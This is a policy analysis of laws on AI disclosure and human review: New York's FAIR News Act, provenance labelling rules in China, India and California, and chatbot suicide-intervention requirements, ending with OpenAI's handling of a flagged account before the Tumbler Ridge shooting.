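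Some press coverage mixed up the versions of the bill. *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (Manfredi, 2026) credited it with safeguards for journalists as well as a label, but those safeguards were in the 2025 version, not the one that passed.

On 4 November 2026, the bill was one of 388 awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's action, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), in which the civic group NYPIRG urged her to approve it. She appears not to have signed or vetoed it by early December.

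Governor Hochul's veto of another AI bill on 20 November gives a hint of her view of the FAIR News Act. That bill would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports her objections that it covered all such systems regardless of context, including artistic content, and could violate free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act is narrower because it covers only news media, but it defines news media to include entertainment programming. It also compels the press to speak, which courts may judge more strictly than a warning on a chatbot.

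Hochul could also sign the bill in return for changes. She had reached such deals on at least five of the 61 bills she had just decided, with lawmakers agreeing to pass the changes the following year (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).

### The dispute over the New York bill

Unions led the campaign for the bill. The Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) include memos from unions of actors, directors and journalists, and from unionised newsrooms at ABC News, CBS News, The Atlantic and Fortune. Their arguments concern both readers and jobs. The bill's findings state that AI can quickly produce articles that look professional but contain false or plagiarised material, and that the state has a strong interest in preserving "human news work".

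The NewsGuild of New York (2026) argued that New Yorkers deserve to be able to trust the journalism its members produce, and called the bill "an important first step". The bill was also a retreat for the unions, because it no longer included the review requirement or the job protections. After the vote, the Writers Guild of America East cited a broadcasting industry figure that more than 76% of Americans worry about AI stealing or reproducing journalism. This is weak support for the bill that passed, because labeling AI-written stories does not stop anyone from copying journalism.

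Opponents mainly argue that the state should not interfere in newsrooms. *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, relies on a long-standing US Supreme Court rule against government intrusion into the editorial process. It links to *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), which struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* adds that liability would depend on the tool used rather than on accuracy, so a station could pay a penalty for a true story. It also objects that the attorney general could examine any newsroom to see whether a story needed a label.

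Supporters reply that a label leaves newsrooms free to publish what they like, and that voluntary policies are not enough. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) quotes the argument that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines "at will" and that the guidelines are "not enforceable." It also reports critics' fear that states more hostile to the press would copy the law and use it against outlets they dislike.

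This response works for the label, because one sentence at the top of an article intrudes far less than a candidate's whole reply. It does not address the worry about enforcement, because an elected official with subpoena power could demand to know how a newsroom had produced an unwelcome story. The bill's stated aims don't help its defenders either. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, identifies two of them, trust in journalism and the protection of jobs. A court may accept preventing deception as a reason to compel speech, but protecting jobs looks like a much weaker reason.

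The original review duty would have been harder still to defend, since the state would have dictated a step in the editing itself. The EU's exception restricts press freedom less, because a newspaper can avoid the mandatory label by editing as it normally does. But a regulator who doubts that an article was reviewed will also have to ask how the newsroom edited it.

The second complaint is that the bill is vague. R Street points out that it does not define "substantially", so editors must guess whether AI transcription, translation or summarising counts. The copyright exemption is also hard to apply, because under US federal guidance officials decide case by case whether a work containing AI material reflects enough human authorship to have copyright. R Street expects cautious newsrooms to label everything or stop using AI.

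The broadcasters think the same exemption may leave the law with little practical effect, because almost everything they broadcast is eligible for copyright. If they are right, R Street's fear of mass labelling is overblown, at least for television and radio. Both could be partly right if large broadcasters have lawyers to tell them they are exempt and small websites do not.

The broadcasters also fear liability for national or international stories that they receive from others without knowing that AI wrote them. Lawmakers could fix this problem and still keep the label. The European Commission does not treat broadcasters as deployers if they only transmit content that others made with AI.

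R Street's remaining objection is cost. It cites a 2023 survey in which roughly 70% of journalists reported that their organisations already used generative AI for tasks like transcribing interviews, drafting headlines and translating. National outlets can afford compliance staff, but a local site may stop using tools that help it cover council meetings. A label costs almost nothing, so the expense would come from deciding which stories need one, and clearer definitions would reduce that expense.

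Mandatory review is more expensive. Purnell (2026) argued in *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Set the Already Struggling Journalism Industry* that the first version of the bill would in effect deny media companies one of AI's main productivity benefits. That is true for a site that wants to publish hundreds of unread articles a day. It is less convincing for the article about the wells, which, like the benefits notice, takes less time to check than to write. Mandatory review would also add little work for a newsroom that already edits its reporters' articles.

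### What each design rewards

The table applies the six questions that an oversight rule must settle to the EU exception and to both ends of New York's bill.

| Question | EU exception | New York, 2025 version | New York, passed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | The publisher's wish to leave out the label | Publication of news made wholly or materially by AI | Nothing |
| Who reviews? | People with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor | A "human worker" | Nobody |
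| What must they check? | The substance, including the facts | Not specified | Nothing |
| What power do they have? | An editor can approve, alter or reject | To approve, deny or modify | None |
| What record remains? | No set form, but the publisher must be able to show compliance | None | None |
| Who verifies it? | National regulators | Nobody named in the bill | The attorney general, for the label only |

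Under the EU design, a news site that expects readers to distrust an AI label has a reason to claim that it reviewed the article. It can avoid the label honestly by checking the article or dishonestly by pretending to. Readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled article is a journalist's work, a chatbot's draft that an editor checked carefully, or a chatbot's draft that nobody read. The publisher's legal responsibility and the threat of a fine discourage false claims, but only if someone has grounds to investigate.

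A publisher that does not mind the label has no such reason to review. For example, a site that makes its money from a large volume of cheap articles can label them all and employ no editors. If many sites do this, readers may stop noticing the label, even though the guidelines do not allow publishers to bury it. The label would then do little to help the resident with the bad well.

New York's passed version gives newsrooms even less incentive to review. If the editor checks every figure in the chatbot's draft and changes nothing because they are all correct, the article needs the same label as one nobody reviewed. Checking facts probably does not make the editor an author for copyright purposes. Substantial rewriting might, even if the editor never looks at the water company's report and leaves the wrong figure in. A newsroom that wants to avoid the label would therefore do better to spend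 its time rewriting than checking facts.

The 2025 version gave publishers no easy way to replace review with a label, but it had no enforcement clause and did not require the reviewer to check facts. A worker with the right authority could have clicked "approve" on every article without checking the facts.

A better rule would keep the EU's definition of review but no longer exempt reviewed text from disclosure to readers. The news site could state in one line that AI drafted the article and that a named editor checked it against the water company's report. It would also keep the draft and the approved version so a regulator could see what the editor changed. Publishers could do this voluntarily today. A law requiring it would face the same press-freedom objection as New York's label, probably in a stronger form, because publishers would have to disclose how they edit as well as which tools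 they use.

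## Checking where content came from before it goes online

Unlike an editor who asks a chatbot for an article, a video platform that receives a clip from a stranger doesn't know whether AI made it, so it has to find out where the clip came from before it can label it. It relies partly on provenance data, which is information attached to or hidden in a file that records its origin and whether AI made or changed it. A provenance check means reading or testing for this data before publication. Software does nearly all of the checking, even where the law calls it "verification".

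Suppose a campaigner who wants the council to repair a road bridge uses an AI video generator to make a clip of it collapsing, and posts the clip with an explanation. Someone else uploads the clip to another platform without the explanation, and residents start to believe the bridge has collapsed. A driver also films a real crack in the bridge and sharpens the picture with an AI tool. A good system would label the campaigner's clip as AI-generated without discrediting the driver's footage of the real crack.

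### From the AI product to the label

1. The AI product marks the file. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, for example, put both a visible watermark and machine-readable metadata on their videos, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025).
2. A user uploads the file, and the platform asks whether AI made it.
3. The platform's software looks for provenance data. It may also run a detector, a program that estimates from the picture or sound itself whether AI was involved.
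4. The platform adds a label or publishes the file without one.

A provenance check reads data attached to a file about its origin, while a detector infers the origin from the content itself. If the provenance data is missing, the check finds nothing, but it rarely mistakes a real video for a synthetic one. A detector can miss AI content and can also flag real footage as synthetic.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

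Metadata is information stored in a file to describe its content, such as the date of a photograph. Ordinary metadata is easy to change. A standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, makes changes detectable. The AI product writes a record of how it made the file, computes a short digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a secret key. A platform can check the signature with a matching public key. If anyone alters the content or the record after signing, the check fails.

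The resulting records are called Content Credentials. The Washington Post found that the credentials of a Sora video included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Editing software can add its own entries, so the record for the driver's film could show that a camera captured it and an AI tool only sharpened it.

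The signature doesn't help once the provenance record is gone. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which Sora videos saved with the download button kept their credentials, but copies saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as" had none. Whoever downloaded the bridge clip could have removed its provenance data without knowing it existed. A screen recording would also have lost the data, because it creates a new file.

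A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. People can crop out or blur a visible one. Invisible watermarks are small changes to the pixels or sound that a platform can detect only with the right software. They can survive a copy that loses the metadata, but heavy editing may destroy them.

Asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to check whether a video is AI-generated. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard of three leading chatbots on Sora videos without watermarks. The chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of prompts, depending on the chatbot. These were general chatbots rather than purpose-built detectors, so the test doesn't show how well a platform's own software works.

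### How often platforms label marked files

The C2PA standard is voluntary, and a platform can ignore the provenance data or read it without showing it to users. The newest audit is *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026 by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. A journalist there made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14% (15 of 105 images).

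Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, was larger, covering 516 posts on the same platforms. Indicator found correct labels on 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%, and TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved.

Part of the fault lies with the AI products, because platforms can't read a record that the generator never wrote. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai site, even though it sits on the C2PA's steering committee. Other failures happen after a platform reads the record. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in the C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

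The journalist knew that every file was synthetic, as in a test that plants known errors for a reviewer to find. The files came from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output. A deceptive clip from a tool that adds no marks would be harder to catch, so platforms probably do worse than these rates against people who want to deceive. The audits included no real footage, so they can't show how often platforms wrongly label it.

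### China's three labels

China made both marking and checking compulsory on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The company behind an AI product must add metadata to each file, identifying the content as synthetic and giving the company's name or code and a content number. The measures encourage invisible watermarks but do not require them.

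Many outputs also need a label that people can see or hear. A user can ask for a copy without one, and the company may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must then keep a log for at least six months. This exception does not cover the metadata.

When someone uploads a file, the platform's check can lead to three different labels:

- Confirmed: the metadata clearly identifies the content as synthetic, and the label tells the public so.
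- Possible: the platform finds no such metadata, but the uploader declares the content to be synthetic. The label tells the public that it may be.
- Suspected: there is no metadata or declaration, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of AI. The label describes the content as suspected of being synthetic.

The wording reflects the strength of the evidence. The campaigner's original clip would get the confirmed label. The copy without metadata, uploaded by someone who declares nothing, would get the suspected label only if the platform found traces, and otherwise no label. After labelling a file, the platform must add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata, which could help the next platform.

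Users must also declare synthetic content when they publish it and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the marks, or supply tools for doing so. The measures leave penalties to other laws. They don't set a minimum accuracy for detectors or require a person to look at suspected cases.

Before listing an app, an app store must ask the developer whether the app generates synthetic content and, if so, verify the developer's materials on how the app labels it. This could block a video generator that doesn't label its output before anyone uses it to make a clip. But the measures don't require the store to generate a test clip and inspect the file, and a generator that people use through a website never goes through an app store.

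China also has a mandatory technical standard for the marks. Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos (2026), in *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next*, credit China with placing duties on AI companies as well as platforms. But they warn that real-name registration and compulsory logs allow content to be traced directly to the person who made it. The metadata used to warn residents about the bridge clip could also help the authorities find a critic of the council.

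### India's check before publication

India's IT ministry, MeitY, issued its rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They cover realistic audio, images and video of people or events but not text, according to *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Routine edits that do not materially change the content are exempt, so the sharpened film of the crack would probably need no label, although a detector might still find traces of AI in it.

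In India, platforms with more than five million users must ask users before an upload goes online whether the content is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and prominently label anything that the declaration or the check confirms as synthetic. MeitY's official FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, gives the example of a form with "AI-generated: Yes/No", where the platform then checks the answer using metadata and detection signals. Unlike China's rules, India's have no weaker label for doubtful cases.

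The label is only for permitted content. If the second uploader deceptively presented the collapse as real, the clip would be prohibited, as are forged documents and non-consensual intimate images. Platforms must use technical measures to keep such content off their services.

A platform that fails in these duties can lose its safe harbour, the protection in section 79 of India's Information Technology Act against liability for what users post. The government confirmed this to parliament in July 2026, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). A platform counts as having failed if it knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on content that breaks the rules. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the rules do not clearly define what counts as knowing, or settle whether a platform could lose its protection over an accidental miss. They expect cautious platforms to label so much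 content that users stop noticing the labels.

MeitY has since proposed a stricter rule in an April 2026 draft, which would require labels to stay visible for the full duration of the content instead of requiring them to be prominent, according to Outlook Money's *MeitY Proposes Continuous Labels On AI Content* (2026). Comments closed on 7 May, and the ministry does not appear to have adopted the change by early December. On 6 August, a minister still described the duty to parliament as clear labelling and traceable metadata, according to ProKerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

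The same package would oblige platforms to follow the ministry's advisories and guidelines or risk legal action. This would let the ministry add details to the labelling duty without amending the rules each time. An official said in August that the ministry might bring this part into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The government already uses advisories for publishers. In November it asked news sites and streaming services to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content and the time-stamping of visuals, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

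### Why one flag in three can be wrong

A detector that is usually accurate can still wrongly flag many real videos, because most uploads are real. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 videos, of which 10% are synthetic, and its detector flags 90% of the synthetic videos and 5% of the real ones. It would correctly flag 90,000 synthetic videos and wrongly flag 45,000 real ones.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
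|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Real | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector is right about 945,000 uploads, so its maker could advertise 94.5% accuracy. Yet one in three of its flags (45,000 of 135,000) is on real content. These rates are illustrative, but real tools may do worse. A critic quoted in Entrepreneur India's *India's New IT Rules Clamp Down On AI-Generated Content and Rampant Misuse* says a detector from C-DAC, an Indian government research centre, is at most 89% accurate. If that tool erred equally often on real and synthetic files, it would correctly flag 89,000 synthetic files and wrongly flag 99,000 real ones.

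Provenance data helps a platform catch more synthetic uploads but makes the detector's own flags less reliable. Suppose signed metadata identifies 60,000 of 100,000 synthetic uploads, and the detector checks all other uploads. It finds 36,000 of the remaining 40,000 synthetic files and still wrongly flags 45,000 real ones. The platform now catches 96,000 synthetic uploads instead of 90,000, but more than half of the detector's flags are wrong. This is a good reason to give files flagged only by the detector a weaker label, as China does.

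At two minutes each, checking all 135,000 flags would take moderators 4,500 hours, or 600 working days of seven and a half hours. They would never see the 10,000 synthetic files that the detector missed. They might not do much better than the detector on the flagged files either, since the surest way to find out whether the bridge has collapsed is to call someone in the town.

### The dispute over the Indian rules

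The government argues that realistic fakes can mislead people, violate their privacy and threaten national integrity, and that users should know when what they see is not authentic. According to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), a senior ministry official also argued that large platforms already have sophisticated detection tools and that the rules only require checks they already do.

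WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, considers detectors useful as a supplement to provenance data but far too unreliable for deciding whether a platform has obeyed the law. In *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), it reports that its own benchmark found inconsistent results across file types and contexts, with significant numbers of misses and false flags.

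The Indicator audits cast doubt on the official's argument. If platforms already did these checks well, Instagram would probably have labelled more than 14% of the test images. Either the software failed to recognise the rest or Instagram chose not to label them. A legal duty can help if Instagram chose not to, but if the software is at fault, threatening the platform will mostly produce more wrong flags.

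WITNESS staff expect this because, as Alimardani and colleagues point out, a platform that leaves synthetic content up may lose its legal protection, while one that wrongly removes real content faces no consequence. They describe a case from Tehran in late December 2025, in which someone had used AI to sharpen a blurry image of a protester facing security forces. The scene was real, and independent fact-checkers had verified it, but the Iranian government pointed to the traces of AI and dismissed it as a fabrication. A council that didn't want to repair its bridge could dismiss the driver's film in the same way.

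A detector can only report that AI was probably involved, whereas a C2PA record could show what the tool changed and what the original looked like. India requires permanent metadata where technically feasible, but WITNESS objects that the rules name no open standard and require no signature, so one platform may be unable to read another's data or tell whether anyone has changed it. The required identifier points to the service that handled the file but does not record what the AI did.

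WITNESS also complains that the burden falls on platforms rather than on the companies that build AI models, but this is less certain. The rules apply to any "intermediary" whose service enables people to create synthetic content. According to ANI, the government told parliament that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does. Some image and video generators may therefore have to mark their output, but a developer cannot be sure from that answer whether theirs must.

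The lack of an appeal is the most serious of these defects. WITNESS found no requirement to notify users whose content a platform wrongly flags or to let them challenge the decision. Any detector will wrongly flag some content, and at the rates in the table it would do so 45,000 times per million uploads. Having a person review appeals would take far less work than having one review every flag, because only some of the affected users would appeal, and those who filmed the scene themselves could supply the original file.

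### California's provenance laws

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, enacted in 2024 and amended by AB 853 in 2025) has required developers since 2 August 2026 to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). State authorities can seek civil penalties, but private individuals cannot sue.

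As AB 853 described it, the tool only has to recognise content from the developer's own system. A resident checking the bridge clip would have to guess which company's product made it, and that company might not offer a tool. On 12 August, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled five of the six.

SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, amended California's AI transparency law again and took effect immediately. It rewrote the duties on detection and provenance data and extended the law to generative AI systems of any size that are publicly accessible in California, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. Previously, the law covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The extension matters because someone who wants an unmarked clip can switch to a less popular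 generator.

California's AB 853 requires large platforms, those with more than two million monthly users, to detect and disclose provenance data from 1 January 2027. They will also have to show users whether content is AI-generated or altered and let them inspect the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. Duties for sites that host AI models begin in 2027, and those for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028.

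The table compares the three systems, assuming that the collapse clip carries an honest caption and so does not fall into India's prohibited category.

| What the platform receives | China | India | California, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse clip with intact metadata | "Synthetic" label | AI label | Disclosure of the provenance data |
| Clip without metadata, but the uploader declares it | "May be synthetic" label | AI label | No data to disclose |
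| Clip without metadata or declaration, but the detector flags it | "Suspected" label | AI label if the platform treats the flag as confirmation | No data to disclose |
| Clip that the platform fails to recognise | No label | No label, and possible loss of protection if the failure was "knowing" | No data to disclose |
| Real film of the crack, wrongly flagged | "Suspected" label | AI label, with no required appeal | No label based on a detector's guess |

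California's approach will wrongly label few real videos, but it will miss any clip that has lost its provenance data. India accepts more wrong labels in the hope of catching those clips. A state that wanted to limit both errors could combine California's developer duties with China's "suspected" label and let uploaders appeal to a person.

### Where a person remains

The uploader usually knows the most about where a file came from, and may have made it. But a deceptive uploader has a reason to answer "no" when asked whether the file is AI-generated, and an honest one may not know. For example, the resident who found the collapse clip online and shared it in alarm could truthfully say that it came from a friend.

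A platform can send doubtful cases to a human moderator, but the Chinese measures do not require it to. The Indian rules allow "other suitable mechanisms" besides automated tools, so a platform may use moderators but does not have to. Nishith Desai Associates note that manual review is a heavy burden at this scale. A platform could therefore comply with either set of rules without any employee watching the bridge clip.

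The trade publication Press Gazette recently introduced MadeByHumans, a voluntary system that runs several AI detectors on text and images before publication. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet* that an editor must review flagged material before overriding the warning. The system records which checks took place. Articles that pass can carry a badge that links to a certificate, and a different badge is available for articles whose publishers disclose AI assistance.

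Press Gazette had a practical reason to build the detector. It says it has identified more than 1,000 articles based on comments from "experts" who were AI-generated. A detector could prompt an editor to try to call such an expert before publication, which is more useful than a label afterwards. Such a call is also closer to the substantive review that Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act rewards than anything platforms must do, but confirming that an expert exists does not establish whether the quotation is true.

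Press Gazette describes itself as independently verified, but the technology comes from a joint venture it half owns with Flip-Pay, its paywall supplier. According to Abu-Fadel, its announcement gives no accuracy or false-flag rates and describes no outside audit.

Those error rates matter even more in a newsroom that receives few AI-written articles. If 10 of 1,000 submissions were synthetic, a detector with those rates would flag 9 of them along with about 50 genuine ones. Editors who found that five out of six warnings were false might soon override them by habit. Press Gazette could check this by publishing, from its own records, how often its editors override a warning and how often those overrides prove wrong.

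## When a person must step into a chatbot conversation

When trouble starts in a chatbot conversation, the company may have only minutes to find a person who can help, whereas a newsroom can hold a doubtful article until someone has checked it. In December 2025, China proposed requiring human takeover, in which a person replaces the chatbot mid-conversation, whenever a user raised suicide. It dropped the requirement before the rules took effect.

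A student might spend most evenings talking to a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, and then tell it late one night that she is going to kill herself.

### From the flag to the response

Software first has to flag the conversation. A person then reads it and decides whether to take over from the chatbot, refer the student to a crisis line, contact her family or the police, or do nothing. OpenAI follows a similar process for users who may harm others, according to a company blog post quoted by CP24 (2026). A small team trained on the company's usage policies reads flagged conversations and can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may inform the police.

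The software can fail to detect a suicide risk because the person isn't yet considering suicide when they use the chatbot. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* describes a woman who went to the cinema with her husband, suddenly felt ill and attempted suicide the same evening. If her psychiatrist had asked at their last session, she would truthfully have said that she wasn't considering it. Other patients deny being at risk when they are. The software also raises false alarms, for instance about a novelist's draft or a nurse's question.

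A reviewer who opens the student's conversation may see only a few lines, without knowing her age, her location or whether she has written this before. The student may have logged off by the time anyone reads it.

Every response carries risk. An employee who takes over may have no training in crisis counselling. The student may ignore a hotline number. Her emergency contact may be asleep, or may be the person she is afraid of. Doing nothing is right for the novelist, but the student could die as a result. Ending the conversation or banning her account leaves her alone when she most needs help.

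### What China proposed and what it enacted

The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft on 27 December 2025. Article 11, as translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, required companies to prepare soothing messages and offer professional help to users at high risk. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, "human operators shall take over the conversation", and the company had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

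The final rules dropped the requirement for human takeover. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they have been in force since 15 July. Article 13, translated in full in the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires the company to intervene with necessary measures, such as providing help, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. It does not mention an employee joining the conversation. The list of topics for the companies' security assessments also changed, from "human takeover measures" to the management of interventions.

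| Situation | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User shows extreme emotions | Company takes "necessary measures" to intervene | Chatbot produces calming content and encourages the user to seek help |
| User raises suicide or self-harm | A person takes over, and the company alerts the guardian or emergency contact | Company intervenes, for example by providing help, and alerts the guardian or emergency contact |
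| User faces a major financial loss | Soothing messages and an offer of professional help; for elderly users, also an alert to the emergency contact | Same as for suicide |
| Who must supply a contact at registration | Minors and elderly users | Users in general |

The final text thus relies less on the company's staff and more on people the user already knows. A company could probably comply by sending automatic messages to the student and her mother, without any employee reading the conversation. It can still choose to use human operators.

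Lawyers differ in how they describe the duty to contact someone. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as mandatory once the company detects a life-threatening situation, which matches the translated article. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes it as required "when necessary". A company that follows the "when necessary" reading takes a legal risk.

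The rules apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless these involve such interaction. Article 13 would therefore probably not apply to a benefits office's chatbot, even if a claimant told it that losing their payments had made life not worth living.

Fines under the rules themselves are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which threatens a large company far more than the fines do.

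Readers looking up the Chinese rules may still find the abandoned version. For example, *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) lists immediate human intervention among the requirements, which was accurate for the draft in January.

### The case for takeover and Daum's criticism

Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, explained the draft in an official commentary that Geopolitechs summarised. Li warned of leaks of intimate data, emotional dependence, and weak age checks and content filters that could endanger vulnerable users. Li cited US lawsuits alleging that the companion app Character.AI had induced suicidal behaviour in teenagers. One aim of the rules was to "protect life and safety". This explains why the regulator wanted companies to intervene, but not why a person had to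 do it.

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Singer and Sheehan (2026) understand the instinct to have a person take over but call takeover "logistically complicated". They cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's criticism that another person suddenly joining a sensitive conversation could make matters worse if the user thought it was private.

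Daum's criticism is strongest when the employee takes over without warning. The student has been confiding in a machine, perhaps because it is a machine, and now learns that a stranger has been reading her messages. If the employee pretends to be the chatbot, the student may not notice, but the company is deceiving her. The Chinese rules also require companies to make clear that users are dealing with AI, and that notice becomes false when a person takes over. The criticism is much weaker if the chatbot first asks the student whether she would like to talk to a person and connects her only if she agrees.

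The final text avoids Daum's problem of a stranger joining the conversation but creates a similar one, because the student's mother gets a call about something her daughter told only the chatbot. Such calls will rescue some users, but others will see them as a betrayal.

The Chinese authorities do not appear to have explained why they dropped takeover. Daum's criticism may have contributed, and so may cost. Before the final text came out, Singer and Sheehan observed that China had spent three years simplifying compliance to avoid holding back its AI companies.

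### How many people takeover would need

No regulator seems to have published a staffing estimate, but figures from OpenAI allow a rough one. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is an estimate of how many users have such conversations, not of how many conversations there are or how many the software flags. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company now has 1.2 billion weekly users in all. If the 2025 rate still holds and applies to all of them, about 1.8 million people have such conversations each week.

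The table assumes one such conversation per person, which takes five minutes to read and 45 minutes to take over. It also assumes that each employee spends 30 hours a week on conversations and the rest on breaks, training and leave.

| What staff do | Conversations per week | Hours per week | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every conversation | 1.8 million | 150,000 | 5,000 |
| Read every one and take over one in ten | 1.8 million read, 180,000 taken over | 285,000 | 9,500 |
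| Take over every one | 1.8 million | 1,350,000 | 45,000 |
| Read every flag from imperfect software | 13.6 million | 1,130,000 | 38,000 |

The last row shows how false alarms add to the workload. It assumes the software flags 90% of users at risk and 1% of everyone else. It would then correctly flag 1.6 million people and wrongly flag 12 million, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Just reading these flags would take nearly as many staff as taking over every genuine case.

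If staff took over every genuine case, they would be handling about 8,000 conversations at once on average, and more at peak times, at all hours and in dozens of languages. At $50,000 each, 45,000 employees would cost $2.25 billion a year. A very large company could perhaps afford this, but it would struggle to find that many people trained in crisis work. Reading every flagged conversation and taking over one in ten looks more manageable, if the software raises few false alarms and the readers correctly identify which conversations most need a person.

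For small companies, the problem is round-the-clock staffing. At the same rate, a companion app with 100,000 weekly users would have 150 such conversations a week, enough work for about four people, but keeping one person on duty day and night takes six. The actual number of conversations could also be much higher, because people may turn to a companion app when they are lonely or distressed.

### California and New York rely on referral

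California's and New York's companion-chatbot laws both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but neither appears to require a person to read or join the conversation. Under California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, the chatbot must refer users to suicide-prevention resources when there is a danger of self-harm, as Singer and Sheehan explain. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, calls for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

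Under either law, the student would get a message with a crisis line number. If she calls, she reaches someone whose job is to handle such calls, which may well be better than reaching an employee of the chatbot company. She also decides whether to involve another person. The weakness is that if she doesn't call, nobody knows she may need help.

California lets users sue, which gives companies some freedom to choose their safeguards but makes them pay damages if those safeguards fail. Singer and Sheehan contrast this with China's reliance on detailed instructions and supervision by the regulator. A large damages award could cost a company far more than China's maximum fine of 200,000 yuan. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a family may struggle to prove that a better protocol would have prevented it.

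In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the two state laws and concludes that the American approach leaves users to manage their own relationships with AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect them more fully. In those extreme cases, the two approaches have become more similar since China dropped its requirement for human takeover. The main remaining difference is that a Chinese company must alert someone the user knows.

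### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The victims were Van Rootselaar's mother and half-brother, five students and an educator, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. About 25 other people were injured, and Van Rootselaar died by suicide.

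OpenAI had flagged the ChatGPT account of the shooter, Van Rootselaar, in June 2025. According to the Wall Street Journal's reporting, as summarised by Israel National News, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, which set off automated alerts. Employees debated whether the posts pointed to a real threat, and some urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it.

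OpenAI banned the account of the shooter, Van Rootselaar. It did not inform the police, mainly because it had not identified "credible or imminent planning", Cheng and Jones reported for Reuters. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic.

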